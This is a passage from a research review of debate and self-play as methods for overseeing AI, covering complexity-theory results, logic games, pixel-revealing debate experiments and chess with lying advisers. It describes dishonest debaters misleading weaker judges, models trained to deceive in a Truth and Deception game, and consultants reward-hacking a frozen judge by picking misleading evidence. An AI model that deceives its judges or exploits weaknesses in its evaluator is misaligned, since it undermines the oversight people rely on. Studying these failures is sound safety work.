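Skill gained in a contest can clearly carry over to other tasks, but the contest itself may not be the cause. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a 4B model on 100 games without self-play, using only the rewards built into the games. The model then solved 63.5% of the problems in a test from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, and beat copies trained on mathematics or code. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model that, after training only on puzzles, could solve more hard mathematics problems when given many attempts at each. The training lengthened its calculations and checks, but also made it less likely to abandon a failing approach. A bonus for novel reasoning partly prevented this side effect and improved the transfer.

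Good reasoning habits can also disappear on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used RLVR to train a model to work backwards from the output of a short program to the inputs that could have produced it. On problems like those in training, the model got about 90% right and usually reasoned step by step. When the output and the input had different lengths, it often tried every possibility instead, and its accuracy dropped to 6%. Practice on problems with only one solution restored much of the step-by-step reasoning. A debater could likewise learn to argue carefully about easy questions but fail to do so on hard ones.

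In *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model by self-play on strategic games, then placed it in systems where several models work on a question together, including one in which they debate. Its scores across all benchmarks rose by 3.5% on average. Practice at games can therefore make models more useful in a discussion, though the models debated when answering questions, not during training.

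None of SPIRAL's training games has a judge to persuade. In the negotiation game, a player must persuade the other to accept a trade, but the other player loses by accepting a bad one, and software adds up the final values. Liu and colleagues also tested their models on an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, that relies much more on persuasion. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then guesses. This is closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody contradicts the deceiver. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6% of these games before training and 84.0% after self-play on the three training games, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 75.5%. The results combine both roles, so the trained model may have become better at detecting lies, better at telling them, or both.

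## Logic and optimisation problems rewritten as two-player games

SPIRAL's models practised on games unrelated to the mathematics problems they later had to solve. Another approach is to turn the problem itself into a game, so that a player who learns to win has also found the solution. This is closer to debate, where the players argue about the question someone wants answered. The strongest theoretical claims about how capable a debate-trained system could be also come from this kind of conversion.

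### Attacking and defending a statement

Game semantics defines the truth of a logical statement through a game in which one player defends the statement and the other attacks it. *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr, 2021) sets out the rules. If the statement begins with "there is an *x*", the defender chooses *x*. If it begins with "for every *y*", the attacker chooses *y*. For "A or B", the defender picks which half to defend, and for "A and B", the attacker picks which half to attack. A "not" makes the players swap roles. Play continues until only a simple claim remains, such as 1 = 0, which anyone can check. The statement is true exactly when the defender can win against every attack.

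Suppose *x* and *y* can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the statement is "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *x* or *y* is true". The defender moves first and chooses *x* = 1. This makes "*x* or *y*" true whatever value the attacker gives *y*, so the defender always wins and the statement is true. The defender could have lost by choosing *x* = 0, because the attacker could then choose *y* = 0, but the statement needs only one *x* that works.

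Now suppose the statement is "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *x* equals *y*". If the defender chooses 1, the attacker chooses 0, and vice versa. The defender cannot win against a competent attacker, so the statement is false. With the order reversed, "for every *y* there is an *x* such that *x* equals *y*" is true, because the defender moves second and can copy the attacker.

A debate has the same structure. The proposer's answer is *x*, the critic's objection is *y*, and the judge checks what remains. A correct answer is one the proposer can defend against every objection. But a single game shows whether an answer is correct only if both sides play well. In the second example, a careless attacker who copied the defender's choice would lose, and the false statement would appear true.

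### What a perfect debate could decide

Computer scientists classify questions by how quickly the work of answering them grows with their length. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if a question of length *n* takes at most some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*² or *n*³. P contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that such an algorithm can check. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check, even though filling in a very large one may take a very long time. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory. Computer scientists expect it to contain much harder questions too, such as who wins a board game of limited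 length when both sides play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare debate with simpler kinds of supervision, replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*. If *H* has to answer the question alone, it can solve only problems in P. If one player offers an answer *x* and *H* judges it directly, the method reaches NP, because the question becomes whether there is an *x* that *H* accepts. They liken this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model can be far more capable than its judge, but the judge has to recognise a good answer without help. If a critic can then reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that *H* accepts for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With optimal play and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

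The proof uses the standard result that we can rewrite every question in PSPACE as a statement in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, ending in a check that *H* can carry out. The debaters then play the game for that statement, and the side that is right can always win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose, in a small case, that Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The judge can test one number but doesn't want to test twenty. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows there are only four up to 10, so he challenges the first half. Alice splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second part. She then claims one prime in 6–7 and one in 8–10, and he challenges 8–10. Two splits later she is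 left claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge notices that it is 3 × 3. If Alice had told the truth at the start, every half that Bob could challenge would have been correct.

Each split roughly halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 splits. The judge only checks some additions and tests one number.

Later work has reduced the judge's share further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, so about 23 bits are enough for a million steps. For essentially every problem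 that debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

This is encouraging for training with human judges, because debate would otherwise take up much of their time. But a person can seldom judge one step of an argument about physics or law without knowing what its terms mean and how it fits into the rest. Irving and colleagues feared that judges who see only a small part of a long debate would make more mistakes. The count of bits also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice still has to write out a million results, and Bob has to find the wrong one.

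### Cross-examination and NEXP

The halving method works only if Alice can state each part of her claim precisely. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics problems at OpenAI in 2019 in which human debaters could not do this. In one debate, an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that water will spill over when the air escapes, because "the displacement of the iceberg" increases. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater can use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that an increase makes the water spill.

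Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen anything said since. The honest debater asks it what "the iceberg" includes, then attacks whichever half of the argument the answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the contradiction to the judge. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters because a developer can restart a model from any point in the transcript.

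In theory, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. For a question of length 100, checking could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the evidence could be about as long, too long to write out in a debate. But earlier copies of a debater answer without knowing which part of the evidence the opponent will challenge, so the debater has to behave as if all the evidence were fixed in advance, and the judge needs to see only the disputed part.

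Hubinger argued from this result that debate would be performance-competitive. NEXP covers nearly every interesting problem that anyone could solve, and two rival proposals, in which people evaluate a model with the help of other models, had been shown to reach only NP. The comparison became less favourable to debate less than two months later, when Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) proved that both rivals reach at least as far as debate without cross-examination. The paper also described a version of amplification that goes beyond NEXP. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who is consulting the model. This version lets people and models pass around references to texts too long to read, and it can in principle decide any question that a computer can decide.

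### From perfect players to trained ones

These theorems describe what a judge could reward if the debaters had unlimited ability, but they don't give debaters that ability. Irving and colleagues' method for counting the primes among *n*-bit numbers needs only about *n* rounds of debate, but the best counting algorithm they cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. For 200-bit numbers, the judge would have about 200 easy rounds to follow, while a debater using that algorithm would need roughly 10³⁰ steps to find the count it is supposed to defend. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years.

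Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and expect no practical system to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude, more modestly, that debate would be limited by the models' ability and the success of training rather than by the judge. That would still be valuable, because a method that rewards only what the judge can recognise unaided may stop improving a model that is capable of more.

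A commenter on Hubinger's second paper raised the stronger objection that if no physical machine can efficiently solve problems outside P, no trained model will play these games perfectly, so we can't draw conclusions about the models we can build from an argument that assumes perfect play. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know the goal of training, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best policy is some reason to trust it. The same commenter pointed out that complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is NP-hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P.

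NP may also cover much of the work that developers want done. Whether a statement has a proof within a given length is an NP question, because a program can check a proposed proof quickly. The computer-checked proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis both answer questions of this form. In theory, debate has an advantage only when no short, checkable evidence exists. Planning against an intelligent opponent is one such case, and judgements that depend on weighing many considerations may be another.

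Complexity classes also don't measure how much training a method needs, which affects whether it can compete with other methods. Two methods can reach the same class while one needs a thousand times as many training examples. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because a debater must be unpredictable to the opponent's copies but consistent with its own. If so, training might never converge. An honest debater with limited ability may also be unable to find the flaw in a very long argument, and the same problem arises with long texts.

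### Finding the highest safe rung

In *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019), Ruiyang Xu and Karl Lieberherr at Northeastern University tested whether programs could learn such games in practice. They started with a puzzle about dropping jars from a ladder. A jar survives a fall from any rung up to some height and breaks from any rung above it. The player has *k* identical jars and *q* tests, can reuse a jar until it breaks, and must find the highest safe rung. The optimisation problem is to find the tallest ladder for which some plan always succeeds.

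In an example with two jars, two tests and a ladder with three rungs, there are four possible answers, since the highest safe rung may be the first, second or third, or no rung may be safe. The defender claims that two tests are enough and drops a jar from the second rung. The attacker, who plays nature, chooses whether it breaks. If it breaks, either the first rung is safe or none is, and a drop from the first rung shows which. If it survives, the highest safe rung is the second or third, and a drop from the third rung shows which. Two tests are enough in both cases, so the defender wins.

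With a fourth rung, there are five possible answers. Whichever rung the defender tests first, one result leaves at least three of them, and the attacker chooses that result. The one remaining test can separate only two possibilities, so the defender loses. Two jars and two tests can therefore handle at most four possible answers.

To find the maximum, the defender first proposes a size. The attacker can argue either that it is too large, and play the jar game as nature, or that it is too small. In the second case, the players swap roles and the attacker has to show that a ladder one size larger also works. The defender can withstand both attacks only by proposing the maximum.

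Xu and Lieberherr trained the players using AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network guides a search and the players start by playing randomly. Each training round used 100 games of self-play. With seven jars and seven tests, the defender learned to halve the possibilities with each test, which is the best strategy and handles up to 2⁷ = 128 possible answers. With 129 possible answers, the defender never found a way to win, because none exists. The program also got the right results with three jars and seven tests. In the full game, which includes choosing the size, play settled after about 80 rounds of training.

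The researchers knew which moves were correct because this puzzle has a simple known solution. If *N*(*k*, *q*) is the largest number of possible answers that *k* jars and *q* tests can handle, then

*N*(*k*, *q*) = *N*(*k* − 1, *q* − 1) + *N*(*k*, *q* − 1).

The first term covers the case where the jar breaks, and the second the case where it survives. *N* is 1 when no jars or no tests are left. For seven jars and seven tests, the answer is 128, which takes 49 additions to calculate. The game with 128 possible answers has only 4,257 positions, so an ordinary program could also have examined them all almost instantly. Xu and Lieberherr did not compare their method with any other solver. They chose an easy problem to test the idea, and acknowledged that their program was slow.

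In a second paper, *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, Xu and Lieberherr (2020) moved to a problem as hard as any in PSPACE. They generated 20 random statements like the examples with *x* and *y* above, half of them true, each with 21 variables and a check made up of nine clauses. They treated each statement as a separate game to learn. The two players needed separate networks, because a single network confused their opposite aims.

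On all 20 statements, the player that could in theory always win came to dominate, so the program's answer was right each time. But when the researchers tested the trained player against every possible sequence of opposing moves, it won an average of 87% of games for true statements and 85% for false ones, whereas a perfect strategy would have won them all. The program could therefore reach the right answer without having a complete argument for it, much as a debater could be right but unable to answer every objection.

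The statements were again small. Twenty-one variables allow about two million combinations of values, few enough for a simple program to try them all. Xu and Lieberherr used an existing solver, GhostQ, to check whether individual moves were correct, but they did not compare its speed with their program's or test which could handle larger statements. They said they aimed to show that one general method could learn to solve such problems, not necessarily to beat solvers designed by hand.

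Xu and colleagues returned to the jar puzzle in 2021 with a framework for turning logical statements into games. Their main experiment still used seven jars, seven tests and 128 possible answers, and they compared only versions of their own program. The version closest to AlphaZero failed to eliminate its mistakes within 100 rounds of training. A version that kept its search statistics from one search to the next eliminated its mistakes in 35 rounds. The AlphaZero-like version could also succeed, but only with four times as many simulations per move.

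The researchers also gave the attacker in the jar game a smaller network than the defender's, because it chooses only between "breaks" and "survives". Training then needed two or three more rounds on average, but each pass through the training data took about two seconds instead of ten. If criticising an answer is easier than producing one, a developer might similarly save money by using a smaller critic in a debate. But that critic would have to do much more than choose between two words, and a weak one would miss errors.

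The three papers show that self-play can find correct strategies for games made from logical statements. They contain no evidence that it is faster than specialised solvers or can handle larger problems, so they provide little evidence about whether it can compete with those solvers.

### Problems recast as games for one player

DeepMind's better-known conversions of problems into games have no opponent. AlphaTensor, from 2022, searches for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The "board" is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. The player tries to turn every entry into zero in as few moves as possible. Any sequence of moves that does this is a correct algorithm, so anyone can check the result exactly.

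AlphaTensor improved on methods that people had worked on for decades. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it reduced the number from 98 to 96. Days later, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95, and in 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93. AlphaTensor did not improve on 49 for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a method with 48 that also works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them, so it has no opponent either.

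AlphaDev (2023) plays a similar game with sorting programs. Each move adds one low-level instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. It found a program that sorts three items with 17 instructions instead of 18. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70% for very short lists, but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. A widely used C++ library adopted the new routines. The following month, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster way to sort three items.

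AlphaProof applies the idea to mathematics. The position is a list of statements still to be proved, each move is a step in a Lean proof, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a geometry program, which solved a fourth, it reached silver-medal standard, the first medal-level score by an AI. Some of its solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard within the time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. AI can now do mathematics far beyond the level of these scores, as the Riemann hypothesis proof shows.

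### The opponent or the exact check

DeepMind's three programs had an exact measure of success but no opponent, and each beat the best earlier methods. Xu and Lieberherr's programs had both an exact measure and an opponent, and solved problems that a simple program can solve by trying every possibility. The comparison is unfair to two-player games, because DeepMind had far more computing power and chose different problems. Still, it shows that turning a problem into a game can work without an opponent if a computer can check the result.

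An opponent becomes useful when a solution has to work in too many situations to check one by one. A plan for the jar puzzle covers only 128 outcomes, so a program can test them all. If a plan has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, no program can test them all, but a good opponent may find an outcome where the plan fails. An exact check is still needed to confirm the failure.

None of the experiments measured how much the opponent contributed. An experiment could do this by training the defender against attackers that choose at random, search without learning, or learn, with the same amount of computing each time. Xu and Lieberherr did use an opponent that tried every move, but only to test the players after training. Their results show a weakness of learned opponents. Once one side plays perfectly, the other loses whatever it does, so it gets no reward for playing better. In debate, a critic facing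 a proposer that is nearly always right could stop improving in the same way, and then miss the few errors that remain.

Theory also suggests that the opponent matters less when a problem is fully formal. Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted player, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). The judge catches false claims by asking random questions. This works when the whole calculation has a precise mathematical description, but it fails in general when some steps depend on a source that the judge can only consult, such as a person's opinion of a passage in a contract. Debate still works then, which is one of the main theoretical reasons for having an opponent.

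Chen and colleagues also narrow this advantage. They doubt that real debaters will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, so they look for methods that need only one player. One of their methods works if a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the final result. The judge can then check a random sample, which must be about ten times as large if the result tolerates 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 1%. This could suit estimating the average quality of many documents, but not checking a contract that one bad clause can ruin, because a random sample would probably miss that clause, whereas a capable opponent would go straight to it.

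## Guessing an image from a few revealed pixels

The logic games all ended in a claim that a computer could check exactly. In their own experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge that often makes mistakes, a small neural network that sees only a few pixels of a picture. They wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but that was hard to arrange with the language models of 2018, so they gave the debaters more information instead by showing them the whole picture.

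### The 2018 experiment

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. If the digit is a 5, the honest debater claims that it is a 5, and the dishonest one claims that it is, say, an 8. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. They choose which pixels to reveal, but they can't misreport a pixel or reveal a black one. The judge then scores all ten digits, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins.

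Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random sets of six pixels and then kept it fixed during the debates. From six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. An untrained search program played both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and checking the judge's verdict at the end of each. The liar could try all nine wrong digits on every picture, and won if any of them fooled the judge. Even so, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the pictures.

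If arguing for the true digit beats arguing for any false one, a debater free to choose does best by naming the true digit. The honest debater's win rate therefore estimates proposer accuracy, even though the debaters in the experiment did not choose their roles.

The liar had to name a digit at the start. In a variant without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels. The order of play also mattered more. The honest debater won 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second, compared with 87.4% and 90.4% under the rule. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a mathematical model of such games to show that if swapping the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A developer can run this test without knowing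 the correct answers.

The comparison with random pixels was weak. Half of the pixels in each debate came from a player who could see the picture and wanted the judge to get it right, so the debate pixels were likely to be more informative than random ones. The experiment can't show whether the critic helped, because nobody tested a single player choosing all six pixels.

The experiment also doesn't show how much computation it would take to train debaters. In place of perfectly trained debaters, it used a search that had direct access to the judge and started afresh on every test picture. With six moves, nine lies and three repetitions of each game, the search used about 1.6 million continuations per picture for each order of play.

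### A remake with a stronger rival

In August 2026, researchers published a remake that compared debate with consultancy. They divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them, which allowed 58,905 possible selections. The pictures came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each of which has ten classes. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each set, removing simple statistical differences between the classes so that the judge had to recognise more complicated patterns.

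In consultancy, the consultant names a class and shows the four cells that best support it. In debate, a proposer names a class, and then the proposer and a critic each show two cells. The critic tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class. Neither the consultant nor the proposer is rewarded for being right. They name whichever class will score highest with the judge, which is the true class only if it is the easiest to defend.

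The remake's main measure is how often the proposer names the correct class. This is proposer accuracy, which the remake calls "selection accuracy", and it matters most to a developer because users of a debate-trained model receive the proposer's answer. Judge accuracy is a separate measure of how often the judge, after seeing the cells, considers the correct class most likely.

The researchers also varied the players' strength. A player at full strength always picks the option with the best score. A weaker one, called a quantilizer, ranks the options and picks at random from a top fraction of them. This limits how often it can land on a rare, harmful option. If it chooses from the top 1%, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as under a purely random choice. At the weakest setting, every selection of cells is equally likely, and the player names the class with the highest average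 score over all selections, which amounts to a vote among all the judge's partial views of the picture.

### Results with a frozen judge

In this part of the remake, the judge was trained on random cells and then frozen. The program searched every possible selection and reply, so the strongest players played perfectly. The table gives the proposer's accuracy in percent when the debaters reveal one cell at a time. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole picture.

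| Pictures | No selection skill | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

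Consultancy got worse as the consultant grew stronger, losing between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. Among 58,905 selections there are usually a few that make the judge confident of something false. A consultant choosing at random rarely finds them, but a perfect one always does, which is a very simple form of reward hacking.

This hardly hurt debate, because a misleading pair of cells helps the proposer only if the class still scores well after the critic has added two more. At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six versions, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

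But debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's scores over all selections, which requires no skill in choosing pixels. Even with two equally strong debaters, at the best strength for each version, debate was ahead by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six versions. The judge identified an MNIST digit correctly only 60.6% of the time from a single random selection, but 93.5% of the time when its scores were averaged over all selections. Debate therefore looks 35 points better than random evidence if the judge gets one random view, but only about two points better if it gets many. The 2018 experiment made only the first comparison, so its large gain may have had little to do with the contest between the debaters.

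Averaging also takes little computation and, like majority voting, needs no critic. In a later test on whitened FashionMNIST, with a different judge, averaging 256 random selections gave the right answer 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for averaging all 58,905.

When the critic was stronger than the proposer, the proposer named the true class slightly more often, but the judge became less accurate at reading the four cells because the critic had chosen two of them to lower the judge's confidence. Judge accuracy alone would have made the stronger critic look like a failure, although it improved the answers that users would get.

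### Training the judge on the game it judges

A judge trained on randomly selected pixels treats all evidence as if it were chosen at random. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model similarly draws the right conclusion from each revealed fact but ignores that a debater selected it. A better judge would infer that a debater who could have revealed any part of the image but chose an ambiguous stroke probably had nothing better to show.

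The researchers let the judge learn this. At every step of training, the search program found the best play against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted towards the correct class. Each method could query the judge 1,296 times per picture. Consultancy used these queries to evaluate 1,296 random selections. In debate, the proposer considered 36 pairs of cells and the critic considered 36 replies to each pair.

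Irving and colleagues had warned against training the judge together with the debaters. Such training requires the right answers, which debate is supposed to do without. The remake trained the judge to bring it closer to the one assumed in the complexity theorem, which has limited computing power but no other weaknesses. The results are therefore more informative about the theorem than about what a developer without an answer key could achieve.

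The next table gives proposer accuracy when the judge also knew which classes the players had named. Each debater revealed two cells at once.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.42 | 75.46 |
| Debate, critic names no class | 93.37 | 75.36 |
| Debate, critic names a class at the start | 94.02 | 76.23 |
| Debate, critic names a class at the end | 94.05 | 75.50 |

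Debate's best lead was 0.77 points. Differences this small may be chance, because the researchers trained only one judge for each method on each set of pictures. On CIFAR-10, with 144 selections for each method, debate reached 45.99% and consultancy 44.94%. The researchers estimated that this difference was not statistically significant.

A stronger consultant had done worse with a frozen judge, but consultancy no longer had this weakness. In a related run on whitened FashionMNIST, letting the consultant search 1,296 selections instead of 324 raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%, well above the 64.6% from averaging.

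These judges' best guess almost always matched the proposer's class, but training had taught them to score false claims lower when the revealed cells exposed them, so the proposer seldom gained by lying. The judges also made little use of the contest, since accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the cells to hide who had revealed which.

When the judge couldn't see the named classes, its accuracy on MNIST depended on whether it knew who had revealed each cell. With a critic who named no class, accuracy was 92.3% if the judge knew and 87.0% if it didn't. Consultancy still did better, at 95.8%.

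*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which training the judge makes an opponent necessary. Suppose every picture shows both sea and sky, and the task is to tell boats from islands. A helpful player who knows the answer could show the judge some sea for every boat and some sky for every island. The judge would learn this code and always be right, although neither sea nor sky is evidence of a boat or an island. A hostile player breaks the code by showing sky when the picture contains a boat. The judge then learns to distrust both sea and sky, and the helpful player has to show the boat.

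The remake's consultant would name whichever class scored higher, whether or not it was correct, so it is not helpful in this sense. A judge relying on such a code would often be wrong and would learn to ignore it. Consultancy therefore already included some of the pressure that a critic is meant to provide, which may be one reason adding a critic helped so little.

### Two lessons about the rules

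When the judge couldn't see the claims, letting the critic name a class at the start reduced judge accuracy on MNIST to about 58%, no better than with random cells, although the proposer's class was still correct up to 94% of the time. The reward was the judge's score for the proposer's class minus its score for the critic's. If the proposer had named a class that no rival could beat, the critic's best reply was to name the same one. The reward was then zero whichever cells the players showed, so neither had a reason to show useful ones.

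This matters because the original proposal allows both debaters to give the same answer. Forbidding that would be difficult with open-ended questions, where it is often unclear whether two answers really differ. The researchers suggest that the critic should name a class only after all the cells are visible, so that the proposer still needs convincing evidence and the critic can't make the debate pointless in advance.

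The judge's training target also mattered. In one design, the judge learned to predict whether the proposer's claim was correct instead of which class the image belonged to. For ten of the thirteen judges trained this way, proposer accuracy ended at about 10%, which is chance, even though the judges' training error kept falling. This may be because a judge can do well at this task by rejecting every claim, since a proposer guessing among ten classes is wrong nine times out of ten.

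### Does the critic do more than prevent reward hacking?

The researchers conclude that the critic mainly keeps the proposer from making the rare selections that fool the judge. Debate did much better than consultancy when the judge was easy to exploit, but no better once training had corrected this weakness. They found no sign of the extra power that debate should have according to the complexity theorem.

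That conclusion fits the numbers, but this game is a weak test of the theorem, which is about a judge who lacks computing power. The judge in the pixel game mainly lacks information. As the researchers note, a judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the revealed cells without help. Debaters can make up for a judge's lack of computing power by pointing to the step that matters in a long calculation, but they can't do that by revealing a cell of an image.

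Two cells per debater may also be too few. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate is sure to reach the truth if each debater can reveal every fact that the answer depends on. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of four particular pixels are white. The judge remains at 50–50 until it has seen all four. A debater who can reveal only three can't settle the question alone, and the opponent can refuse to reveal the fourth. Recognising a coat or a horse is less demanding, but debate still gives the critic half of the very few cells that can be revealed. The researchers suggest testing three cells for the proposer and one for the critic.

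The consultant and the debate had the same search budget of 1,296 trials, but this covered 2.2% of the consultant's possible selections and only 0.37% of the possible plays in a debate with two cells at a time. With trained judges, debates with one cell at a time did much worse, at about 88% to 89% accuracy on MNIST, and the researchers had no clear explanation. A plausible one is that the search was too limited. Debaters revealing single cells considered only six candidates per turn, and the two formats were almost equally accurate in the tests with a frozen judge, where the search was exhaustive.

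Real debaters can also explain what they reveal. Irving and colleagues tried this with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk and draw rectangles, but could reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If the liar replies that it is a blade of grass, the honest debater can point out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The argument narrows until the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, which either can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they ran no formal trial. Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims, which commit a debater to many checkable details, may be critical to debate's success.

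The remake tested a small version of this by letting the players attach a signal, 0 or 1, to each cell. Accuracy hardly changed, and the players mostly used the signals to repeat the proposer's claim, which the judge already knew. Four such signals convey much less than an explanation would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when statements are hard to check. Neither pixel experiment can answer that, because a revealed pixel is always genuine.

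Preventing reward hacking would still help a developer whose judge has errors that training can't remove. Limiting how hard the model optimises prevented it almost as well as debate did here, but only because random parts of these pictures usually indicate the right class. Random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it, so a developer working with long texts could not rely on limiting optimisation in the same way.

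## Chess with lying advisers, and debates between models of unequal strength

Unlike the players in the pixel games, advisers who use words can lie, and a much weaker listener may not notice. Researchers have studied this problem in chess, with lying advisers, and in debates between language models of different abilities. The experiments measure whether a weaker player or model makes the right choice after hearing from stronger ones. But nobody trained the debaters, so the experiments don't compare debate with other ways of training.

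### Why chess suits the question

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed giving a chess player advice from a much stronger program. The program is designed to make the player either win or lose, and the player knows only the odds of each. They suggested setting the odds so that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who always ignored it. The player could then benefit only by telling good advice from bad.

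Chess programs have been better than the best humans for many years, so experimenters can make the gap in skill between adviser and player as large as they like. A strong program can also check every suggestion after the game. The player understands enough chess to follow some of an argument, roughly like a person judging a debate between more capable models.

Lying is not easy in this setting. A dishonest adviser has to find bad moves that look good to the player, which takes some knowledge of how people think. It can earn trust with good moves, but these may leave the player in a position too strong to spoil. The honest adviser has problems too, because the best move may look strange and a liar can say anything that an honest adviser can. One of the designs that Miller and colleagues suggested has an honest and a dishonest program debate in front of the player.

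The plan was to train the advisers and an artificial player by AlphaZero's method, and to bring in people later. The trained player's behaviour would show how likely an adviser must be to tell the truth before its advice is worth considering. If the player ignored any adviser less than 40% likely to be honest, that would be worse news than a threshold of 20%.

### Two games of Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported a version with human advisers. A weak player faces a computer while three stronger players give advice in an online chat. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. Each adviser learns only their own role.

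Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating *R*ₐ and player B has rating *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 50%. A player rated 100 points lower expects 36%, and one rated 400 points lower expects 1/11, or about 9%. Only differences matter, and ratings from different organisations are not directly comparable. In the table, the ratings for the first game are Zane's rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, and those for the second come from the website Chess.com, where ratings tend to be higher.

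| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 800–900 | New to chess |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Advisers | 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
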